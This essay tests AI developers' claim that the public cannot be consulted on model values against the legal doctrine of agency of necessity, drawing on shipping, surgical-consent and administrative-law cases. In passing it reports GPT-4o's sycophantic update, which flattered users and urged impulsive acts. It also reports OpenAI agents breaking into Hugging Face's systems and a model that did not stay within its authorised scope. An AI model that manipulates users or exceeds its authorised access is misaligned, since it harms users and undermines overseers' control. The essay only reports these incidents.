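# Could AI developers have asked first? Testing the claim that the public cannot be consulted on AI values

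## Why an agent must ask first if the owner can be reached

Agency of necessity is a common law rule that lets one person (the agent) bind another (the principal) without permission in an emergency, under strict conditions. Normally a principal chooses his agent, or at least leads others to think he has, and a stranger who spends money on someone else's property unasked cannot recover it from the owner. Lord Justice Bowen stated the normal position in 1886, in words that the UK Supreme Court repeated in *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012): "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". English judges have kept this exception narrow. One of their conditions, the communication requirement, is that it was not reasonably practicable for the agent to get the principal's instructions before acting.

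The rule that an agent must ask first if the owner can be reached developed at sea, but the excuse that there was no time to ask is also used on land. Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, decide what those systems favour, refuse or treat as right on matters where reasonable people disagree. No electorate has given them authority to do this. A developer might answer that the decision could not wait, and that the public cannot be contacted for instructions the way a single owner can. Courts have long distinguished good excuses of this kind from bad ones, and the conditions they apply can be used to test the developer's answer, though only by analogy.

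### The master and the distant owner

The typical agent of necessity was the master of a merchant ship. A storm might force him into a foreign port for repairs that cost more than the money he had on board, where local merchants would not lend on the credit of an owner they had never met. Vollans's *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* traces the doctrine to this predicament. The master could sell part of the cargo or hypothecate it, which means pledging it as security without handing it over. The usual instrument was the bottomry bond, a high-interest loan secured on the ship, its freight earnings and sometimes the cargo. If the ship never arrived, the lender lost the money. In other emergencies, the master might have to throw goods overboard or hire salvors (professional rescuers of ships) to save the cargo.

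A ship's master is always the agent of the shipowner, who appoints him. The cargo owner has merely bought carriage for his goods, and the master becomes his agent only in special cases of necessity. Sir Robert Phillimore, who called the master an "involuntary" agent in such cases, drew this distinction in *The Onward* (1873), a judgment on which the Court of Appeal relied in *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990). In *The Onward*, the lenders lost their claim on the cargo because the master had not communicated with its owners, as the law required, before he pledged it.

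Lord Kingsdown gave the reason for the rule in Cargo ex the Hamburg, an 1860s appeal to the Privy Council over another bottomry bond. When something must be done with the ship and the goods, and nobody on the spot has authority to decide what, the law presumes that the master has that authority because "the owners have no means of expressing their wishes". If the master can reach the owners and they can give their own orders, he does not become their agent, "because the necessity which creates it does not arise". The master of the Hamburg had had a reasonable opportunity to get directions from the cargo owners, so the bond did not bind the cargo.

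On this reasoning, danger to the goods is not enough to give the master authority. If the owner is standing on the quay, the owner decides, however urgent the repairs. Good judgment doesn't give the master authority either, so he may have no right to make a choice even if a sensible owner would have made the same one.

American courts adopted the rule. Chief Justice Drake, in the US Court of Claims, called the duty to communicate before pledging cargo "so nearly universal" that only extraordinary circumstances could excuse a master from it. *The Julia Blake* (1879) concerned a ship bound from Rio de Janeiro to New York that put into St Thomas in distress, where the master sought to raise money against the cargo. The federal Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York held that a master in this position must tell the cargo owner that he needs to pledge the cargo, not merely that he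 needs to spend money. An owner who has heard only that there is trouble has had no chance to say whether his cargo may be pledged.

In Cargo ex Argos (1873), the Privy Council found that the ship's master could not have obtained instructions. The Argos carried petroleum from London to Le Havre and arrived late in the Franco-Prussian war, when munitions filled the port and the authorities forbade the landing of flammable goods. The master moved the petroleum into lighters in the outer harbour. The shippers could apparently have collected it there, but they made no arrangements. He waited as long as the port would let him and then took the cargo back to London, and the ship's owners successfully sued for the freight. The Privy Council said his authority rested on necessity and would not have arisen if he could have obtained instructions.

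Lord Sumption, in the UK Supreme Court, read the case differently, as one of bailment, the law on holding another person's property. The master of the Argos had kept looking after goods he could not leave behind, and his side claimed the cost. He had not committed the cargo owner to a contract with anyone else. The House of Lords had held in The Winson that a bailee can recover his expenses without showing that the owner was out of reach. The full communication requirement applies where someone purports to decide for the owner and commits him to the result.

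### The Choko Star

The modern authority is a 1990 case known as The Choko Star, after the ship. She loaded soya beans and sunseeds at Rosario for Italian ports, and on 27 May 1986 she ran aground in the River Parana in Argentina. Her master could not refloat her without help. According to the salvors, a representative of the shipping side made an oral agreement with them on 29 May. On 30 May the master signed Lloyd's standard salvage agreement, a printed contract used worldwide, whose wording makes the signatory an agent for the ship, her freight and her cargo. The salvors refloated her and she completed the voyage.

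The shipowners settled with the salvors. The cargo owners, who had not expressly authorised anyone to hire salvors for them, took part in the arbitration under protest, paid what the arbitrator awarded, and asked the court to declare that the agreement had never bound them. They conceded that they would have owed a salvage award under general maritime law if the master had accepted help without agreeing special terms. In a second action, against the shipowners, they alleged that the master had passed over local tugs and salvors in favour of a European firm with no men or equipment in Argentina and little experience of the Parana.

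Mr Justice Sheen, at first instance, found for the salvors. He thought that if the master had implied authority to make a reasonable salvage contract for the ship, the master must have had it for the cargo too. On appeal, the salvors extended this reasoning and argued that the master could bind the cargo owners even if he had ample time to contact them, and even if they had a representative on board whom he could ask.

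The Court of Appeal rejected the argument unanimously. Lord Justice Slade called Sheen's inference from ship to cargo a non sequitur, because the master is the shipowner's agent from the start but not the cargo owner's. Lord Justice Parker looked for an implied permission in the contract of carriage and found none. He imagined two cargo owners within easy reach who both knew of experienced local salvors offering good terms. If a bystander had asked them, when they shipped their goods, whether the master could hire whomever he liked without consulting them, neither would have said "of course". Asking lets the owner exercise his right to decide and share anything he knows that the master does not.

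The salvors made two further arguments, both similar to ones made in debates about AI. They said that the old cases concerned acts against the owner's interest, such as selling or pledging his goods, whereas a salvage contract preserves them. Both judges accepted the difference but held that an agent who acts for the owner's good must still ask. The salvors also said that the rule would put rescuers in an impossible position, since they would have to find out whether the master had consulted the cargo owners before they could rely on his signature, and ships might be lost in the meantime. Parker thought this argument weaker than it looked, because in very many salvage cases urgency will prevent communication "even in modern conditions", or the master will not know who the cargo owners are, and in either case he can prove true necessity.

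Slade set out the conditions for an agency of necessity in salvage:

1. It is necessary to take salvage assistance.
2. Reaching the cargo owners, or getting instructions from them, is "not reasonably practicable".
3. The master or shipowners act in good faith in the interests of the cargo.
4. It is reasonable to enter into the particular contract.

All four conditions must be met, so good faith and a sensible contract do not make up for a failure to ask. Slade recorded that the parties agreed on the list. Nobody argued over its wording, which is a reason not to rely too much on any single word. The court also never found out whether the master could have reached the cargo owners in the three days between the grounding and the signature. Sheen had tried the legal issues without evidence. The appeal judges set his order aside and held that only a true agency of necessity could bind the cargo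 owners.

Munday, in *Salvaging the Law of Agency* (1991), saw the two decisions as a victory for legal principle over commercial practicality "for the time being". The qualification was right, because the law later changed. Parker and Slade had both said that English law might be better with a wider rule, such as the one in Article 6 of the International Convention on Salvage 1989, but had declined to introduce one themselves. Article 6 gives the master authority to make salvage contracts on behalf of the owner of the property on board without having to ask first. According to Shaw, in *The 1989 Salvage Convention and English Law*, the Convention became part of English law on 1 January 1995. Section 224 of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* now gives it legal force. The trade publication Conventus Law concludes that the article dispenses with agency of necessity for these contracts.

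So the best-known modern statement of the communication requirement comes from salvage law, where the requirement no longer applies. It is still a useful model, but it shows that an agent can have standing authority to act without asking, and there may be good practical reasons for this. In salvage, that authority came from a treaty between states and an Act of Parliament. The salvors of the Choko Star had asked a court for it, and the court had refused.

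### How hard the agent has to try

Judges have often described the communication requirement in terms of impossibility. The Privy Council said in Cargo ex Argos that getting instructions was "not possible", and the UK Supreme Court in 2012 still described the case law as requiring that communication with the owners be "impossible". Slade's phrase, "not reasonably practicable", is milder, and it covers both a master who has no means of getting a message to the owner and one who gets a message through but has no prospect of an answer before the ship breaks up.

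The Privy Council had made the duty depend on the prospect of a timely answer as early as The Bonaparte (1853), and the American judges in The Julia Blake wrote of communication that was "practicable", so the dates do not support a steady relaxation from the stricter wording to the milder one. "Impossible" is perhaps best read as shorthand for the milder test. Few people are literally impossible to contact if the agent has unlimited time and money, so under a literal reading the doctrine would almost never apply. The milder wording is also fairer for judging AI developers, since a developer who fails it would fail the stricter one too.

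Even under the milder wording, convenience does not excuse an agent from asking the owner. LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law*, a study page for law students, gives the example of the Court of Appeal case *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920). The railway company had agreed to carry tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London, by ship to Weymouth and then by train. Bad weather held the ship up for three days, and a strike then delayed the unloading at Weymouth. Some of the tomatoes had begun to go off, and the company's staff doubted that the rest would reach London fit for sale, so they sold the tomatoes locally without contacting the owner. The court held the company liable because it could have asked him.

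Springer is a harder case than the bottomry bonds, and so more useful, because the goods really were perishing. The railway had not caused the weather, and the case against it did not depend on bad faith. A local sale may even have been the best course open. But there was time to send a message, and the owner might have had another buyer or preferred to take his chance on the London market. The decision shows that an agent holding perishable goods must still use the limited time available to ask the owner.

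Courts have similarly softened the word "necessary". In *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872) Sir Montague Smith said that a course is necessary "in a mercantile sense" if a wise and prudent man would judge it apparently the best for the person he acts for. On its own, that test of the decision to act would be far too generous, because any confident agent could meet it. The communication requirement does much to keep the doctrine narrow. Vollans partly disagrees. He argues that, in an age of mobile phones, email and instant money transfers, the main bar to the doctrine is how strictly courts identify a necessity to act at all, rather than the ease of getting in touch. If he is right, some agents will fail because nothing compelled them to act when they did, before anybody checks whether they could have asked.

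English judges have been slow to extend agency of necessity, so they are unlikely to apply it to software. *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* recalls Lord Chorley's complaint that Baron Parke, in an 1841 judgment, "glared upon" the doctrine's early growth "with Medusa-like effect". Railways did get a version of it, and the law let a wife pledge her husband's credit on a similar basis until Parliament abolished that power in 1970.

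### The circumstances that decide

In The Hamburg, Lord Kingsdown also rejected any universal rule for when a master must ask, and described two extremes. A master plainly must ask when the cargo belongs to a single person whom he knows, the ship lies in or near that person's country, messages travel surely and quickly, the delay would be slight, the goods will keep, and the loan is so large that the cargo is sure to come within the bond. When all of these conditions are reversed, he has no duty to ask. Cases in between depend on their circumstances.

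Under a bottomry bond, the lender was repaid first from the ship and her freight, and from the cargo only if those fell short. A small loan might therefore never affect the cargo owner, but a large one certainly would. Kingsdown's point about the size of the stake is that the more certain a decision is to affect the owner, the stronger his claim to be heard before the master makes it.

Each of these circumstances has a counterpart for an AI developer. In the last column below, a channel is a way of getting an answer from the principal, whether through a legislature, a court or a public consultation.

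| Circumstance in The Hamburg | What favours asking | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and identity of owners | One owner, known to the master | Whose answer would count as the public's? |
| Nearness | Ship in or near the owner's country | Is there a competent body within the developer's reach? |
| Means of communication | Sure and speedy | Which channels can return an answer, and how reliably? |
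| Delay caused by asking | Slight | How long would each channel take? |
| Perishability | Goods that will keep | What would waiting destroy? |
| Size of the stake | Loan certain to fall on the cargo | How far does the decision affect people who had no part in it? |

Kingsdown did not say how much weight each of his circumstances should carry, and the AI case lies between his extremes. The public is as far from a single known owner as one can get, which counts against a duty to ask, as it does for a ship with a general cargo and many consignees. But the means of communication are better than anything he could have imagined. The remaining rows depend on facts about particular decisions and channels, and a developer's excuse has to rest on those facts. He would not have accepted a general remark that technology moves fast and politics moves slowly.

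### The developer as master

A language model's values, loosely its stable tendencies to favour some answers and refuse others, form in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing, and picks up many attitudes on the way, some of them conflicting. The developer then trains it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and training adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. In another, a second model compares the answers using written principles. Developers may also train the model on examples of good conduct and add standing instructions that it receives whenever someone uses it.

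Somebody has to decide what counts as a better answer, so developers write values documents, which set out how a model should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. Much of the content is uncontroversial, such as honesty about plain facts. Other parts are value decisions, meaning choices about what the model should favour, refuse or treat as right where people reasonably disagree. Examples include how far a model should defer to an adult who wants to take a risk with his own health, whether it should give a view on abortion when pressed or only set out the positions, and when it should refuse a joke about a religion. The document records what the developer was aiming for, but training is inexact, so the model's behaviour can differ from it.

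A developer can't avoid these choices by leaving the model alone. After its first stage of training, a model already leans one way or another, and a developer who releases it in that state has accepted those leanings. A developer about to release a model is therefore in a similar position to Kingsdown's master, who had to act when nobody present had authority to decide what to do.

In the analogy, the developer is the ship's master, the public is the cargo owner, and a decision about AI values corresponds to the sale, pledge or salvage contract. A developer who makes such a decision without the public's authority can claim necessity only if it was not reasonably practicable to get the public's instructions first. The comparison has no legal force. The judges who made the doctrine were writing about ships, horses and tomatoes, and Vollans considers new technology only as a means of reaching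 the principal. Any developer could argue necessity, whether or not one has done so.

A serious objection to the whole comparison is that a model belongs to the company that built it. The master's power over cargo needs explaining because the cargo belongs to someone else. On this view, a developer no more needs the public's authority for its values document than a newspaper needs it for its editorial line, and customers who dislike the result can go elsewhere.

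Phillimore's distinction between ship and cargo helps show what is right in this. Much of a model's conduct is the developer's own business: its tone, the products it supports, the tasks the company would rather not sell. The developer needs no one's permission to decide these. That changes as the model's answers begin to shape what large numbers of people read, believe or can get done, including people who never chose to use it. The developer is then deciding matters in which others have a stake, and if it says it does so on the public's behalf, it is acting as an agent and needs some source of authority. Exactly where the developer's own business ends is open to argument. A developer that claims to speak only for itself does not have to meet this test, but then it cannot also claim to act for everyone.

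The analogy is loose in other ways too. The master usually had the goods in his care under a contract, whereas a developer has contracts with its users but not with the public at large, although Vollans notes that courts have not always required a prior contract. A developer also chooses when to release a model, unlike a master caught in a storm. The consequences of failing the test differ as well. If the master could have asked and did not, his contract does not bind the cargo owner. If a developer could have asked and did not, its values document remains lawful and may be a very good one, but the developer can no longer justify it by saying that it had to decide for the public because the public could not decide for itself.

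Outsiders also find it hard to check whether the justification holds. Vollans points to a paradox in the shipping version. A third party dealing with the master can rely on his authority only if all the conditions hold, but cannot find out whether they do and is not entitled to rely on the master's word. A member of the public reading a values document is in a similar position. The document sets out what the developer decided, but whether the developer could have asked first depends on when it had to decide and how quickly anybody could have answered.

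## How long a decision about an AI model's values can wait

In November 1848 storms drove the Bonaparte, a Swedish schooner carrying iron and timber to Hull, back to the Swedish coast with a leaking hull. Its owners, most of them farmers, had no ready cash for repairs and told the master to borrow the money. At the port of Stromstad he raised £392 at a premium of 15 per cent, on a bottomry bond dated March 1849 that pledged the ship, its freight and its cargo. The ship reached Hull that April. The owners of the iron, who lived in Hull, denied that he had the right to pledge it.

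In *Wilkinson v. Wilson* (1853), the Privy Council held that a ship's master had to write to the cargo owners before pledging their goods because, given the distance between Sweden and England and how messages travelled between them, he could have had an answer within a reasonable time. It still upheld the bond, because the British consul had written to Hull about the damage on the master's behalf and nobody had replied. The consul's letter did not ask for money or mention repairs, so it would have given the owners too little information under the standard that the Circuit Court, S.D. New York, set a generation later in *The Julia Blake*.

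Lord Kingsdown tidied the wording of the rule in The Hamburg. The version the Court of Appeal quoted in the Choko Star case requires the master to ask, or at least try to, if it is "rational to expect" an answer "within a time not inconvenient" in the circumstances. The test is what he could foresee, so a master who had good reason to expect no reply is excused for not asking even if the post would in fact have been quick. If he had good reason to expect a reply and never wrote, he cannot rely on the fact that the mail boat later sank. "Inconvenient" refers to the state of the ship and her goods, not to the trouble of writing letters.

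### Reply time and deadline

The rule compares two quantities. The first is the reply time, R, which is the time needed to put a question to a body, have it decide, and receive the answer:

R = time to ask + time to decide + time to return the answer

The second is the deadline, D, the latest time at which a decision could be taken without losing what the decision was meant to protect. It usually falls before the loss itself, because carrying out a decision takes time too. If the agent learns at time t that he needs a decision, he must ask whenever

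t + R ≤ D

Suppose an agent is in charge of a cargo of fruit that will rot in ten days, and landing and selling it takes two. He must decide by day eight. If a letter to the owner takes three days each way and the owner needs a day to think, the answer arrives on day seven, so the agent has to write. If floods add a day to each journey, the answer arrives on day nine, so he may sell without asking.

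A ship's master waiting for a reply was mostly waiting for letters to travel, since a merchant could decide in an afternoon once he had the letter. The telegraph then removed most of the travel time, with a lasting cable joining Europe to North America in 1866, and courts took the change into account. In *The Circassian* (1869), decided by the District Court, E.D. New York, a creditor of a steamship's owner had seized the ship at Antwerp. Her master borrowed against her on a bottomry bond to free her so that she could sail as advertised. The judge held that a lender must prove both that the ship needed the money and that the master had contacted her owner if he could. This lender had no satisfactory answer to the objection that the master had not contacted the owner. The law report indexes the case under "Telegraph".

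A developer can send a question to a parliament in seconds, but nearly all of the wait is for the parliament to decide. Faster communications therefore help a developer much less than they helped a shipmaster, who waited mostly for messages to travel. A developer is right that email has not made the public easy to consult.

The comparison also separates three complaints that are easily confused. The public is unreachable if no channel could return an answer before the deadline. A channel is slow if it takes a long time to return an answer, but this excuses a developer from asking only if the answer would come too late. A channel is inconvenient if it could return an answer in time, but with more trouble or expense than the developer would like. A nine-month consultation is slow, but we need to know the deadline before we can say whether it is too slow.

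Deadlines are harder to determine than reply times. Waiting nearly always causes some loss, and if any loss were enough, every decision would be due immediately and nobody would ever have to ask. So the test needs a threshold for how serious the loss must be. Kingsdown did not supply one, but judges in cases about surgeons have come closer.

### The patient who will wake up

An unconscious patient cannot answer a surgeon now but probably will be able to in a few hours. In the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), Mr Justice Robins quoted a textbook rule that allows a doctor to go ahead without consent if three conditions are met. First, nobody with authority to decide for the patient is available. Second, it must appear that waiting for effective consent would risk serious bodily injury or death, which prompt action would avoid. Third, a reasonable person would agree to the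 treatment, and this patient probably would too. The second condition is the same comparison of reply time and deadline, but it also requires that waiting risk serious harm.

Two Canadian cases show when a surgeon can act without first getting the patient's consent. In Marshall v Curry (1933), a man went into hospital in Nova Scotia for a hernia operation. According to *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, the surgeon found during the operation that the left testicle was severely damaged and that he had to remove it to treat the hernia. The patient sued because he had not agreed to the removal. The court dismissed the claim because neither side had anticipated the condition and the surgeon had acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life.

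In Murray v McMurchy (1949), a doctor in British Columbia was performing a Caesarean section when he found fibroid tumours in the patient's womb. He thought another pregnancy might be dangerous for her, so he tied her Fallopian tubes during the same operation. The court found no immediate danger that called for sterilising her then. Ruchi explains in a case note, *Murray v McMurchy*, that the husband's signature on a general consent form did not cover the sterilisation. The court awarded the patient $3,000 but no punitive damages, because the doctor had meant well.

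In both cases, getting a reply would have taken roughly as long as it took the patient to become fit to discuss the matter, but the deadlines were very different. Marshall's surgeon had to decide before he could finish the operation he had started. The danger Murray's doctor feared could not arise until she became pregnant again, so she had plenty of time to recover and choose. Asking her first would have meant a second operation, with its own risks, if she agreed, but the court still left that choice to her. *Consent*, a guide for Canadian physicians from the CMPA, which defends them in legal disputes, states the modern rule that an emergency "cannot be a question of preference or convenience" for the person giving the care.

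This pair of cases makes the line look cleaner than it is. *Liability of a Surgeon for the Extension of an Authorized Operation*, a 1956 note in the Duke Bar Journal, called Marshall v Curry markedly liberal and said that a strict emergency rule could be harsh. In one American case, a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear, but the surgeon found that the trouble was in her left. He treated the left ear successfully and was liable for battery. The note favoured weighing the risk and inconvenience of delay against the risk and disabling effect of going ahead at once. This would give a surgeon more latitude to remove a diseased appendix than to take away a patient's voice or her ability to have children.

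This balancing test is more lenient toward AI developers than the emergency rule, and probably fairer, since few value decisions threaten anybody's life within the hour. But the more a decision takes away from people, or the harder it is to undo, the more delay they can reasonably demand. The note also rejected the idea that "good surgery", meaning accepted practice in the profession, could settle the matter by itself, because doctors would then set the limits of their own privilege. An AI company makes the same appeal to accepted practice when it says that every other developer writes its values document in the same way.

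The House of Lords (1989), in a case known as Re F, took it as axiomatic that doctors may give treatment needed to preserve the life, health or well-being of a patient who cannot consent. But Lord Goff said that where the incapacity is temporary, the surgeon should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient recovers consciousness. So in an urgent matter, a small decision may have to be made at once while a larger one waits. The master of the Argos did something similar when he moved the petroleum into lighters, which kept it safe for a while and gave the shippers a chance to say what they wanted done.

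### Four decisions

The first of the four decisions had the shortest deadline. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Staff watched the response for two days and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

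OpenAI said 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and some relied on it for very personal advice. The harm began as soon as the update reached them and grew every hour, so there was no single moment at which it would have become too late to act. To protect those users, OpenAI had to decide what to do as soon as it understood the fault, or within a day or two at most. But it only had to decide whether to restore the version people had been using a week before. How far a model should agree with its users in general is a much larger decision about values, and the emergency did not require OpenAI to settle it that week once the old version was back in service.

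Anthropic's constitution took longer. The company published it in January 2026, replacing a list of principles that it had released in May 2023. The deadline for settling the wording was the last point at which Anthropic could still train its next model with it. The publication date is a poor guide to that deadline, because the text was in use before then. In late 2025 a user got one of Anthropic's models to reproduce much of an earlier version, and Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led the writing, confirmed that the company had trained the model on it.

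If Anthropic had waited, it would have trained at least one more model on older guidance. It argued that a model which understands the reasons behind its instructions handles unforeseen situations better than one with a list of rules. If so, the model's judgement would have been somewhat worse in every conversation until the new text was ready. That loss is hard to measure, and it depends on which passages are delayed. A few months without a passage telling Claude never to help build biological weapons could matter a great deal, because the passage protects people from a catastrophe. Guidance on how Claude should talk about contested moral questions could wait longer. Anthropic also says it expects to revise the constitution, so public input that came too late for one model could still shape the next.

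The third decision was to allow erotica in ChatGPT for verified adults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X on 14 October 2025 that this would begin in December, under a principle of treating adult users like adults. Whether a general-purpose chatbot should offer sexual material, and what proof of age it should require, is a question of values on which reasonable people differ. A delay would only have meant that adults who wanted the feature waited longer and that OpenAI went without whatever those adults would have paid. Launching on schedule also carried some risk, because the company still had to find a reliable way to tell adults from children.

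OpenAI did not launch the feature in December. It moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, and in March it postponed the feature again, saying that other work mattered more to more of its users. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI had therefore delayed the launch by more than three months before shelving it, for reasons that had nothing to do with asking the public.

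The fourth decision, how a model handles party politics, has no launch date of its own. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published in November, describes Anthropic's default. The company wants people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair, so it trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal care and not to volunteer opinions on contested issues. OpenAI had explained its approach a month earlier in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Even-handedness still requires somebody to decide which disputes have two respectable sides and in whose eyes the result should look fair.

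Both companies' models had been answering political questions for years by then, ChatGPT since November 2022 and Claude since March 2023, so some default was always in force. A new default could wait for any later model unless an outside event, most obviously an election, set a deadline. If a model leans one way while millions of people use it to decide how to vote, their votes cannot be rerun afterwards, so the decision has to be made some weeks before polling day to allow for training and testing. But American law fixes the dates of federal elections far in advance, so anyone could have worked out in 2022 that the 2026 midterms would fall on 3 November.

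### When the agent caused the hurry

Comparing R and D leaves a loophole for a careless or cunning agent. If he delays until only a week remains, even a reply that takes two weeks comes too late, and he seems excused. This is self-made urgency, a deadline that exists only because of the agent's own choices or delay.

American administrative law has dealt with the problem at length, because statute normally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. Under 5 U.S.C. 553(b)(B), part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency may skip this step if it finds for good cause that consultation would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish that finding, with brief reasons, in the rule itself. "Unnecessary" covers trivial changes of no interest to the public. "Contrary to the public interest"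 covers cases where the notice itself would do harm, for example by giving people time to exploit a loophole. "Impracticable" is the ground closest to agency of necessity, and covers a rule that has to take effect before comments could come in.

Courts read the exception narrowly. Natural Resources Defense Council v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (2018) concerned a higher fine for carmakers that miss fuel-economy standards. The agency had adopted the fine, then postponed it several times. In July 2017, as the latest start date approached, the agency suspended the fine indefinitely without asking for comments, saying there was no time. A federal appeals court replied that time was short only because the agency had waited for months. It relied on reasoning from a 1981 case about safety equipment for coal miners: if an agency's own delay counted as good cause, any agency that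 disliked consultation could wait until just before a deadline and then claim the exception.

The facts of Mack Trucks v. Environmental Protection Agency (2012) are closer to the situation of a company in a competitive market. In 2001, the agency announced that makers of heavy diesel engines would have to meet a strict limit on nitrogen oxides by 2010. Most manufacturers adopted one technology. Navistar chose another, failed to meet the limit, and kept selling engines by using emission credits saved from earlier years. When the credits had almost run out, the agency skipped public comment and rushed through an interim rule that let Navistar keep selling engines if it paid a penalty on each one. Its rivals sued and won. The court accepted that Navistar and its workers faced serious losses, but held that losses from a risk one company had chosen to take did not justify skipping public comment.

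In Biden v. Missouri (2022), the US Supreme Court considered a rule that required Covid-19 vaccination for staff in federally funded health care. The government had spent two months writing the rule and then skipped public comment, arguing that the rule had to be in force before winter. Opponents said that two months was enough time to consult. A majority of the justices disagreed because two months was a reasonable time to draft a 73-page rule. An agent can therefore take the time a careful decision needs and still be excused for not consulting, as long as he doesn't waste time.

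These cases suggest an amendment to the test. Instead of starting the clock at t, when the agent noticed that he needed a decision, start it at s, when a reasonable person in his position would have seen the question coming. He should have asked if

s + R ≤ D

even if it was too late by the time he got round to it. Marshall's surgeon does well under this version, because neither he nor his patient could have foreseen what the operation revealed. A developer does badly when an election takes it by surprise.

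Moving the start of the clock accounts for wasted time, but not for a deadline the agent chose. The master of the Circassian wanted his ship free so that it could sail as advertised, and a developer may have told customers and investors that a model will arrive in the spring. In such cases, D should be the date the agent would face if he gave up the plans he was free to give up.

In either form of self-made urgency, an agent may still act to stop the harm. OpenAI caused the sycophancy emergency by releasing the update even though some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday, however, people were being misled, and OpenAI could act to stop that, just as a doctor who has nicked an artery should stop the bleeding. But because OpenAI was at fault, it had no right to use the emergency as cover for anything larger.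 Restoring the earlier version stayed within that limit because it imposed no new values on anyone. OpenAI could also have asked in advance, while there was plenty of time, what it should do if an update went wrong. Nobody could have predicted this particular failure, but a company that updates a model used by hundreds of millions of people can expect some update to go wrong.

### Rivals, and a model that must have some values

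Developers have two good arguments against waiting. One is that rivals will not wait. Suppose a careful company holds back a model for six months to consult the public, while its competitors release theirs on schedule and attract its users. At the end of the six months, the public is mostly using models whose makers asked nobody, and the careful company has less money and influence with which to do better. The delay has not given the public any more control. Anthropic accepts part of this premise in its constitution, where it writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It has acted on the same worry. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would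 no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument is strong because it concerns the public's losses as well as the company's. An agent of necessity has to act in the interests of the person he claims to represent, so a fall in market share doesn't count by itself. A shift of users to a worse model might count, but the developer has to show that it would happen. The harm varies from one decision to the next, depending on how many people would leave before an answer arrived, how much worse the rival's values are on the point at issue, and whether asking would delay the model at all. For a question such as erotica, the company can usually release the model with its existing policy and change the policy later.

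No single AI company created the pressure to move quickly, but each adds to the pressure on its rivals. None can stop it alone, and it would be unfair to treat a single developer as though it could. Still, a developer that cites competition as a reason not to wait should be ready to slow down if the others would. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with him. Having taken that position, neither can present the race as beyond the companies' control.

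The other argument is that a model must have some values on release. This is true, since even a model the developer has left untouched has leanings. The developer can ask the public how the model should handle abortion or religious jokes, but the model will respond to those topics in some way from the day it is released, so the developer has to choose before the public has decided.

The usual reply is that a model needs values by the time it is released, but the developer chooses the release date and can postpone it. The previous model is normally still available during the delay, so the public keeps the service but goes without the improvement. This reply is sound, but people who would have benefited from the better model in the meantime do lose something, since it may give safer medical advice or catch more errors in software. On the Duke note's approach, that loss has to be weighed against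 the harm of deciding for people without asking them.

Instead of postponing, the developer could release the model with a provisional default, as a surgeon treating an unconscious patient does what is needed until somebody can answer. OpenAI's change to ChatGPT's instructions on a Sunday night in April 2025 took hours, which suggests that a developer can correct at least some behaviour quickly. Values that go deep into training take longer to change. Users also get attached to what they have. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 on launching GPT-5, enough people protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. A provisional default can become hard to remove because it was there first, so a developer who uses one should set a date for reconsidering it.

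### Release dates in 2026

All of this assumes that release dates can move, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 several did. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, until 28 August. It had also paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described a further change in September, when the company dropped an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat,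 September 2026).

OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than a week before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out. The first half of the competitive argument was therefore correct, but OpenAI postponed its model anyway. A leading AI company under intense commercial pressure can delay a release when it thinks the reason is good enough.

These pauses are limited evidence that developers could wait to consult the public on values. The companies stopped because they feared that their models would break into computers or exceed their instructions, and none of them stopped to ask the public about values. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on sale while it held back the successor, so waiting cost it less than it would cost a firm with nothing else to sell. The pauses with known lengths lasted only weeks. A developer could fairly say that it would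 stop for a dangerous model but not for a dispute about religious jokes. However, a developer who says this is judging which reasons deserve a delay, and can no longer say that delay was impossible.

The postponed erotica feature is better evidence because it involved a decision about values. OpenAI delayed the launch by months, partly to improve its age checks and partly because it had other work to do. If the launch could wait for engineers to become free, it could probably have waited as long for an answer from the public.

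## Who has to be asked

How long an answer takes depends on who has to give it. OpenAI could put a question to everyone who opens ChatGPT and have millions of replies within a day. Congress would take much longer, and no assembly can vote on behalf of humanity. The claim that the public was unreachable may be true of one public and false of another, so nobody can judge a method of consultation until the developer has named the people it answers to.

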